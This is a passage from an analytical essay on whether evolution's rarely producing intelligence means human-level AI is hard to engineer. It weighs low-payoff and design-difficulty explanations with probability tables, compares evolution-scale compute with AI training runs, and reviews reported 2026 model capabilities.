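### The opposite argument from the same history

Other writers conclude from the same history that AI is feasible. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) pointed to octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants as signs that intelligence is easier to construct than people often assume. He saw technology and evolution as essentially the same process, in which many possibilities compete and the best ones survive and combine. If something exists in nature, he wrote, designing an equally good version cannot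 be impossibly hard.

The two rules that Moravec presents as separate are logically the same. Both mean that engineers can build whatever has evolved, but this doesn't imply that they will struggle to build things that evolved rarely or never.

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) gives a shorter version of the argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, can probably produce it within centuries. He notes that one could resist this conclusion by claiming that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This clarifies the argument but does not answer the objection about luck, because someone who thinks human evolution was a fluke will reject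 the reworded premise instead.

Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into smaller steps. One is that evolution did not need extreme luck to produce human intelligence, which is hard to establish because of the observation selection effect. Another is that if the task was not extremely hard for evolution, it will not be extremely hard for engineers. They warn that this step needs support from outside biology, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding new solutions. They add that anyone with enough confidence in AI researchers would not need evolution's example, because they would expect those researchers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

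Moravec and Chalmers's argument for feasibility assumes that engineers are at least roughly as capable as evolution. The argument from rarity, which concludes that AI is difficult, assumes that they are not much more capable. Someone who thinks engineers are far more capable than evolution can therefore accept the first argument and reject the second. The two conclusions are also compatible, since AI could be possible within centuries and still be very hard to build.

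Moravec compares AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. But their example did not make flight easy, because it did not show which design would work for people or how long it would take to find. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of Flapping-Wing Micro Air Vehicles* (2019), drawings from antiquity show that people have long imagined flying machines with flapping wings, yet few aircraft fly that way even now. Flapping is efficient for small animals, but it loses that advantage at the size needed to carry a person.

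Moravec drew from flight the lesson that power matters most. An aircraft with too weak an engine is extremely hard to design, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. In 1976 he estimated that computers were about a million times too slow to match a human brain, and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a reply from the same year, objected that the ideas then current in AI might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec thought human-level machines might arrive in the 1980s, but they did not. In 2010 Chalmers still considered software the main obstacle, and admitted that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but Moravec's forecast shows that knowing AI is feasible is little help in predicting when it will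 arrive.

### What an engineer pays instead

If intelligence is rare because it has a low payoff for animals, that matters for AI only if machines share the same drawbacks. Most of these drawbacks either don't apply to machines or become an expense that someone can choose to pay.

| Drawback for an animal | What an engineer pays instead |
|---|---|
| The brain needs food even in the worst weeks of the year | Electricity, chips and cooling |
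| Every young animal has to grow and train its own brain | Training, paid for once, and a small amount for each copy |
| Births come later and less often | A wait before the system earns anything |
| An early death wastes what the animal has learned | Storage, and new training when a system becomes outdated |
| The head has to fit through the birth canal | Space, cooling and longer connections |

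Energy is the easiest to quantify. A human brain running at 14.6 watts uses about 128 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $19 at 15 cents each. A machine that needed a thousand times the energy to do the same work would use $19,000 of electricity a year, which many employers would pay. At a million times the energy, the bill would be $19 million, and hardly anyone would use the machine for ordinary work. Energy still matters to engineers, but they can buy more of it, while an animal that uses more energy on its brain has less left for reproduction. Engineers can also switch a machine off when electricity is scarce, which an animal cannot do with its brain. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers can run computers on electricity from the start, whereas evolution may have used much of its selective power developing the molecules that supply cells with energy.

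Slow growth matters even less, because software can be copied. If training a system costs $1 billion and a million copies are in use, the training cost is $1,000 per copy. If every copy had to learn from scratch, as every orangutan does, training them all would cost a thousand trillion dollars. An animal's brain has to be useful enough within one life to justify the energy and time spent growing it, but the combined work of all its copies can justify training an AI system.

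Delayed reproduction and the grey ceiling have no close equivalent in engineering, since a company that loses half its machines can load the same software onto new ones. But delay can still end a project if the money runs out before there is anything to sell. Moravec thought AI researchers in the 1970s avoided saying that their computers were far too slow, partly because AI might then seem impractical and lose funding. Funders can create something like a fitness valley by abandoning an approach that needs years of unpromising work. But they can also pay for those years because they want what comes afterwards, which natural selection cannot do.

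An animal that dies early loses everything it has learned, but engineers can save what a machine has learned and load it onto another one. The closest equivalent to an early death is a system becoming outdated. If a better one replaces it after a year, its developer has only that year to earn back the cost of training it.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) discusses the limit on head size. Walking upright constrains the width of the human birth canal, which limited the size of a newborn's head. Growing more of the brain after birth would have eased the problem, but it would have meant a longer childhood, which was far riskier for our ancestors than it is today. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have since relaxed both limits. Computers have neither limit, and engineers can add processors until they fill a building, although signals then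 take longer to cross the machine.

Bostrom and his co-authors write about improving people rather than building AI, but they ask a similar question, which is why a beneficial change to the human body would not already have evolved. They give three possible answers. Circumstances may have changed, so that something whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worthwhile. Evolution may have been unable to produce it. Or people may want something that does not lead to more offspring. In the first and third cases, engineers can succeed without being better designers than evolution. The low-payoff explanation puts AI in much the same position, because intelligence does not have the same drawbacks in a machine as in an animal, and builders do not judge a machine by its offspring.

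Engineers can also score each candidate on intelligence alone and set tests that get harder in small steps. The guppy breeders similarly selected directly for brain size. Natural selection acts on everything that affects survival and reproduction, and Shulman and Bostrom note that much of that selection goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites.

### How low payoff explains the rarity away

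A calculation shows how low payoff affects the inference from rarity. Suppose that design difficulty and low payoff are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that intelligence has a 0.9 chance of being rare if at least one of them is true, and a 0.1 chance if neither is.

| Design is hard | Payoff is low | Probability beforehand | Chance that intelligence is rare | Both together |
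|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to 0.7, of which 0.45 comes from cases where design is hard. Rarity by itself is therefore some evidence that intelligence is hard to design, since it raises the probability of that from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64.

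Now suppose we learn that the payoff is low. Only the two rows with a low payoff remain, and they are equally likely, so the probability that design is difficult returns to 0.5. Low payoff is enough to explain the rarity, so the rarity is no longer evidence about whether design is difficult.

If intelligence is rare because its fitness payoff is low, its rarity is no longer evidence that it is hard to design. It isn't evidence that intelligence is easy to design either, so the probability that it is hard does not fall below 0.5. Anyone with other reasons to expect AI to be difficult still has them.

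If we learned instead that the payoff was not low, the probability of design difficulty would rise to 0.9. An engineer would therefore learn most from animals that clearly stood to gain from greater intelligence, could feed a larger brain and had plenty of time to evolve one, but did not. As the guppy results suggest, such animals are hard to identify.

The result depends on three assumptions. One is that we are certain the payoff is low. If we were only 90% sure, the probability that intelligence is hard to design would be 0.54, so we would still have slight evidence of difficulty.

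Another assumption is that low payoff alone would explain the rarity as well as low payoff and design difficulty together. Suppose instead that intelligence has a 0.5 chance of being rare if only one explanation is true and a 0.9 chance if both are. Rarity then raises the probability of design difficulty to 0.70, and learning that the payoff is low reduces it only to 0.64. These assumptions may be closer to the truth for human-level intelligence. Low payoff explains well why howler monkeys have smaller brains than spider monkeys, but it is less clear that low payoff alone can explain why only one lineage developed language and technology that builds on itself.

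The last assumption, that the two explanations are independent, is not entirely true, because weak selection also makes a design harder for evolution to find. Suppose the probability of design difficulty is 0.6 when the payoff is low and 0.4 when it is not. Learning that the payoff is low then puts the probability at 0.6, instead of the 0.5 it would be if the explanations were independent. But this extra difficulty comes from weak selection, which an engineer avoids by rewarding intelligence directly.

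### Difficulties that come from the way evolution searches

Even if intelligence was hard for evolution to design, it might not be equally hard for engineers. Every intermediate form in evolution has to live and reproduce, but an engineer can leave a machine half-finished for years. Engineers can also copy a part from any machine, whereas a crow cannot acquire a mammal's pyramidal neurons, however useful they might be. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people can also start with a goal and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

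They warn against relying too heavily on this kind of argument, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the most advanced technology. The argument is most convincing when evolution lacked a particular tool that even a brilliant designer would have needed, and that a mediocre one could have used to succeed.

Dividing a design problem into parts can make the search for a solution much faster. Moravec notes that the number of possible designs usually grows exponentially with the number of components. If a device has 20 parts and each could be any of 10 kinds, there are 10^20 possible designs. If an engineer can design it as five units of four parts and test each unit separately, there are only 5 × 10^4, or 50,000, designs to try, though making the units fit together takes some planning. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible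 design, but the search is small enough that someone might finish it.

Evolution also builds in stages, as Moravec says, from proteins to cells to organs. But each stage has to help some organism survive before the next can build on it. Engineers need only a way to test each stage, though they lose much of this advantage if nobody can tell whether one part of a mind works until the rest exists.

Some difficulties would affect any designer. If very few algorithms produce intelligence on any hardware, as in Hard Intelligence, engineers have to search for the same few that evolution did. They may also get stuck with a type of system that works well at first but cannot develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom raise this possibility, though they think people are better than evolution at switching to a new approach. Other difficulties, such as growing a brain from a fertilised egg or sending reliable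 signals through very thin axons, affect only living things.

This uncertainty further weakens the inference from rarity. Suppose that AI has a 0.7 chance of being hard to build if intelligence was hard for evolution to design, and a 0.4 chance if it was not. Even before we consider payoff, the rarity of intelligence raises the probability that AI is hard to build only from 0.55 to 0.59, using the figures from the table. The effect would be larger if engineers faced nearly all of evolution's difficulties, and zero if they faced none of them.

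### Why no animal has wheels

Evolution's failure to produce something may mean little for an engineer, as wheels show. No animal travels on wheels, and biologists disagree about whether this is because wheels would be of little use to animals or because they are hard to evolve, much as they disagree about intelligence.

Some think wheels would be useful but that animals cannot evolve or grow them. Stephen Jay Gould blamed animals' inherited body structures. Richard Dawkins suggested that wheels may lie across a deep fitness valley, since an incomplete wheel would probably not help an animal. A wheel would also be awkward to grow because it has to turn freely, so it cannot be permanently connected to the rest of the body. Muscles could not drive it directly because they work by pulling on the two parts they join.

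Others think wheels would rarely be worth having. Wheels work poorly on rough or soft ground, and people in some regions have abandoned them for that reason. On this view, an animal that evolved wheels would usually do worse than one with legs.

Bacteria show that neither obstacle applies to every living thing. About half of known bacterial species have at least one flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped tail that a rotary motor spins to push the cell through water. Its parts seem to have evolved from older structures with other uses, perhaps including one that injected toxins into other cells. So rotating parts can evolve when the earlier stages are useful for something else, at least at a scale where the motor needs no muscles.

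Neither of the reasons biologists give for the lack of wheeled animals stopped people from making wheels. A cartwright makes the wheel and axle separately before joining them, so an incomplete wheel does not have to be useful. People also built roads, which made wheels worth having in places where they had not been. A cartwright who knew which reason was correct would have learned almost nothing from it about how hard it is to make a cart.

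The wheel is a clear exception to the rule that engineers will struggle to find what evolution seldom finds, but it does not show how often the rule fails. We think of wheels because engineers succeeded with them, and nobody can list the useful machines that neither evolution nor engineers have found. A wheel is also vastly simpler than a mind, so engineers' success with wheels does not show that intelligence is another exception.

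### Whether intelligence is less useful than it seems

Intelligence can have a low payoff because its drawbacks are too great or its benefits too small. Machines avoid many of the drawbacks, but small benefits could still be a problem for their builders. A program that sorts letters by postcode does not need to understand anything else, just as a cactus bee does not need to learn what a flower is. For work that never changes, buyers may prefer a cheap, specialised program to an intelligent one.

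But people want machines to do many things that never helped an animal survive. Bostrom and colleagues note that abstract reasoning brings greater rewards in modern societies than it did among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, and that evolution has done little to select specifically for mathematics or literacy. A machine can also start with knowledge that people have written down, unlike the first copiers in Boyd and Richerson's model, whose companions had almost nothing to teach them.

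Klotz (2026) raises a broader challenge in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that the value of general intelligence is unproven even for the species that has it. Klotz judges biological strategies by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for roughly 3 billion years. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with flexible diets that lived in burrows or water, and mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards. Klotz also cites evidence that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, which fits the grey ceiling.

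Klotz then argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers its own species, through inventions such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The ability to understand and change the world also lets a species do damage it cannot predict or control. Klotz thinks artificial general intelligence would have the same problem even if it shared human values, so those who want to build it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

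The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because they are a group of related species and *Homo sapiens* is a single species. As Klotz acknowledges, it also leaves out the many lineages without much intelligence that died out. No species with human-level intelligence existed during any of the earlier mass extinctions, so we cannot tell from those extinctions how well one would cope.

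For AI, the more important reply is that a species' persistence is a poor measure of how useful intelligence is to someone building a machine. A hospital can benefit from a system that helps diagnose patients whether or not that system belongs to a line that will last 100 million years. Klotz distinguishes survival value from usefulness as a means to other ends, and accepts that intelligence is extraordinarily useful in the second sense. Klotz still argues that the practical case for AI depends on its survival value, because supporters expect it to solve pressing problems and improve human welfare. But the link between welfare and survival is weak, since a new medicine benefits the patients who take it however long humanity lasts.

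Klotz also accepts that AI differs from animals in how it reproduces and how much energy it needs, the differences that matter most to the low-payoff explanation. The argument about self-made dangers doesn't depend on either difference, and could be right even if intelligence turns out to be easy to engineer. If governments found it convincing, they might restrict AI development, which would be an obstacle for builders separate from the difficulty of design.

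## What AI systems show about the difficulty

The argument from rarity implies that engineers will struggle to build human-level AI, but the capable machines that now exist are evidence against this. In one respect, they are better evidence than human evolution, because people would still be here if every attempt at AI had failed, whereas they could not have found themselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

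### The computing needed to re-run evolution

One way to build AI would be to simulate the evolution of nervous systems and let selection find a design again. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do this in a year. If the world's 10^19 insects each have as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10^25 to cover all other animals. The humans alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

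To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. If c is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, the computer must perform

10^25 × 10^9 × c

operations per second. The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Detail of the simulation | c | Operations per second | Total operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
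| Groups of neurons, treated as units | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons with many separate parts | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, but their own inputs put the low end at about 10^34. The difference matters for their claim that even a century of improving hardware would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace leads to about 10^31, enough to reach the published low end but a thousand times too little for the corrected one.

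### How training runs compare

Engineers train large networks of simple units by adjusting the connections to make the network better at predicting the next word of a text. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 additions and multiplications, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 needed in 2018. AI companies don't publish such figures, and this one rests on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). A summary by Epoch AI gives a lower record, about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, but a factor of two doesn't matter here.

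The 10^34 figure is a number of operations per second and the 10^27 figure is a total, so they can't be compared directly. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so even the least computationally demanding re-run of evolution, at 10^34 operations per second for a year, would take 3 × 10^41 operations, about 300 trillion times as many as GPT-6 Astra's training.

Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would match the re-run of evolution that needs the least computing in about 21 years. But the energy they need is doubling every year, and Bhatia cites a forecast that by 2030 the largest will need as much as New York uses today. After another 17 years of doubling, they would need more than 100,000 times that amount.

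### The savings that were foreseen

Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to save computing by selecting for intelligence alone, skipping the evolution of molecules and setting tests that get harder in small steps. Their estimate already leaves out most molecular evolution because it counts only neurons over the last billion years.

Shulman and Bostrom also foresaw less obvious ways to reduce the computation needed. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. A program could do better on both counts. It could also test a simulated animal's abilities in a simple artificial world, without simulating the animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, though a sceptic might insist on a physically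 realistic world, which would require a hopelessly large amount of computation.

They could not say how much all this would save, but suggested it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training GPT-6 Astra took 14 to 15 orders of magnitude less computing than the smallest re-run of evolution would, which is well within that range. But this gap doesn't measure the savings they described, because OpenAI did not run a more efficient version of evolution. The training figure also excludes the failed experiments and earlier models that led to GPT-6 Astra. Even if those used a thousand times as much computing as the final run, the total would still be about 300 billion times smaller than for the smallest re-run.

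### What the systems can do

By late 2026, AI systems could solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Epoch AI and the University of Manchester tested five models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, allowing $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. The models had to write proofs that a computer could check. According to the Chinese news site 3DM's *OpenAI强力新模型！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within those limits and three more with a larger budget, while the other four models solved none. One of the five solved problems was the Erdős–Sós conjecture, about which branching patterns a dense network must contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers.

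*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the AI model GLM 5.3 worked out how to break into six versions of the Firefox web browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the weaknesses they fixed, and wrote working attacks without human help. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and beat the earlier trend.

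These results rule out any version of the design-difficulty explanation that puts such abilities beyond engineers' reach. They also suggest that a smooth path of improvement exists. Bhatia gave three generations of GPT the same opening words about Albert Einstein. GPT-1 continued with a pointless telephone conversation. GPT-2, trained with about 300 times as much computation, wrote a recognisable biography full of errors, including a birth in Berlin. GPT-3.5, trained with 140,000 times as much computation as GPT-1, gave a mostly sensible summary. For about a decade, researchers have found that more computation and more data regularly produce more capable systems.

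If greater intelligence comes largely from using more resources, a builder's main problem is paying for them. That is closer to the low-payoff explanation, since no animal could increase its brain's resources 50 million times. But the comparison is limited because OpenAI changed its methods between models as well as the amount of computing, and because flatworms may not have had the smooth path to greater intelligence that is open to a machine that learns from human writing.

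### Learning from human text

AI's success is much weaker evidence about whether intelligence was easy to evolve. A model that learns to predict the next line of a proof has to pick up some of the reasoning behind it, and people had already done that reasoning. Human ancestors had no such examples to learn from. Even if intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, engineers on that planet could still train machines on what their species had written.

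How much this matters depends on how far human text can make up for a scarcity of workable designs. The table starts with even odds that workable designs are scarce and shows how that probability changes once engineers succeed. The chances of success are invented for illustration.

| How much the text helps | Chance of success if designs are scarce | Chance of success if they are plentiful | Probability of scarcity after success |
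|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Somewhat | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
| A great deal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |

If text hardly helps, success is strong evidence that workable designs are plentiful. If it helps a great deal, success tells us little.

The solutions to the Erdős problems suggest that the systems do more than repeat what they have read, because nobody had written down the answers. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of for matching a text. But the models learned mathematical language and standard methods from people, so these results do not show how far a machine could get without that help.

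A system that reached the same level without learning from anything people had written would be better evidence. Hannun describes several ways to attempt this through artificial evolution. In the most demanding, the designer sets only simple rules, like those of an artificial chemistry, and waits for self-copying structures to appear and compete. We would learn much more about evolution's own task if this succeeded, but it would need far more computing because the simulation would have to evolve whatever the designer didn't supply.

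The designers also had the advantage of knowing about brains. They took the idea of a network of simple units with adjustable connections from nerve cells. The resemblance is loose, and they did not learn from biology how to train such a network, so this knowledge probably helped less than the text did. But it still led them towards a kind of design they knew could work.

### Whether evolution wasted its computing

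The earlier estimate that culture can advance about 100,000 times faster than genes comes from a broader argument that evolution produced ability very inefficiently. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. In that time, evolution makes only one, a slight change in which genes are common. Nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas AI developers put most of their computing into one large model and keep what it learns, rather than training millions of small models and deleting them.

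The argument was a reply to the idea that AI will leap ahead as suddenly as humans did once they had culture. According to the argument, AI has no similar waste left to eliminate. If most of what brains computed was never passed on to the next generation, brains may be much easier to design than the hundreds of millions of years they took to evolve would suggest.

However, evolution preserved more than this argument assumes. Hannun points out that a child can learn so much in a few years because of a genome that took nearly four billion years to evolve. Animals' knowledge was lost when they died, but they passed on the genes that made some of them better learners. Those genes are the closest biological equivalent of the design that engineers need, so the loss of knowledge cannot by itself explain why good learners took so long to evolve. Counting one adjustment per generation is also misleading,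 because selection acts on many variants at once.

The size of a training run leaves out the decades engineers spent searching for good network designs. Hannun treats this search, recorded in research papers and software, as a form of evolution in which some designs persist and researchers modify them further. Hannun also argued in 2021 that AI research should invest more in artificial evolution, since most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution. But the systems that followed became far more capable mainly through larger training runs, which supports the view that much of evolution's computation was unnecessary.

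Current training methods are also wasteful with data. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) say in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that people learn from a million times less data than AI systems do. Their figures imply a smaller ratio of 150,000 to one, since a large model might learn from 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and a person from about 200 million. One possible reason for the gap is that evolution found a much better way to learn, which engineers have yet to discover. In that case, the success of AI would show that some workable designs are within reach, but not that the brain's design is.

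Vegesna and colleagues suspect that the models are too small. By the usual rule, a model that learns from 30 trillion tokens should have about 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from far less text. When the researchers held the amount of text fixed and added computing, the best model size kept growing, as long as they also adjusted the training settings to stop the model from memorising the text. By their formula, the best model for 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the usual rule gives. If they are right, much of the gap comes from a shortage of computing rather than a missing idea. But the evidence for the formula's accuracy extends only to 16 times the computing used to fit it, and applying it to models this large is a very long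 extrapolation.

### Uneven abilities

AI systems that solve open problems in mathematics can be unreliable at office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. Models also differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

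This unevenness suggests that human-level intelligence is not a single design that a machine either has or lacks. It is weaker evidence that the missing abilities are hard to design, because a model may get much less useful practice at writing reports than at writing proofs. A computer can check a proof automatically, but a person usually has to judge a report. Some of the weaknesses are also shrinking quickly. On the same computer tasks, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

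Shulman and Bostrom's warning about chess programs, which play superbly but do not adapt easily to other work, applies less to systems with such a wide range of abilities, though it could still apply to whatever these systems continue to do badly. If their weaknesses disappear with more training and computing power, design was not the obstacle. If some remain however large the models become, engineers may be missing a part of the design that was also hard for evolution to find.
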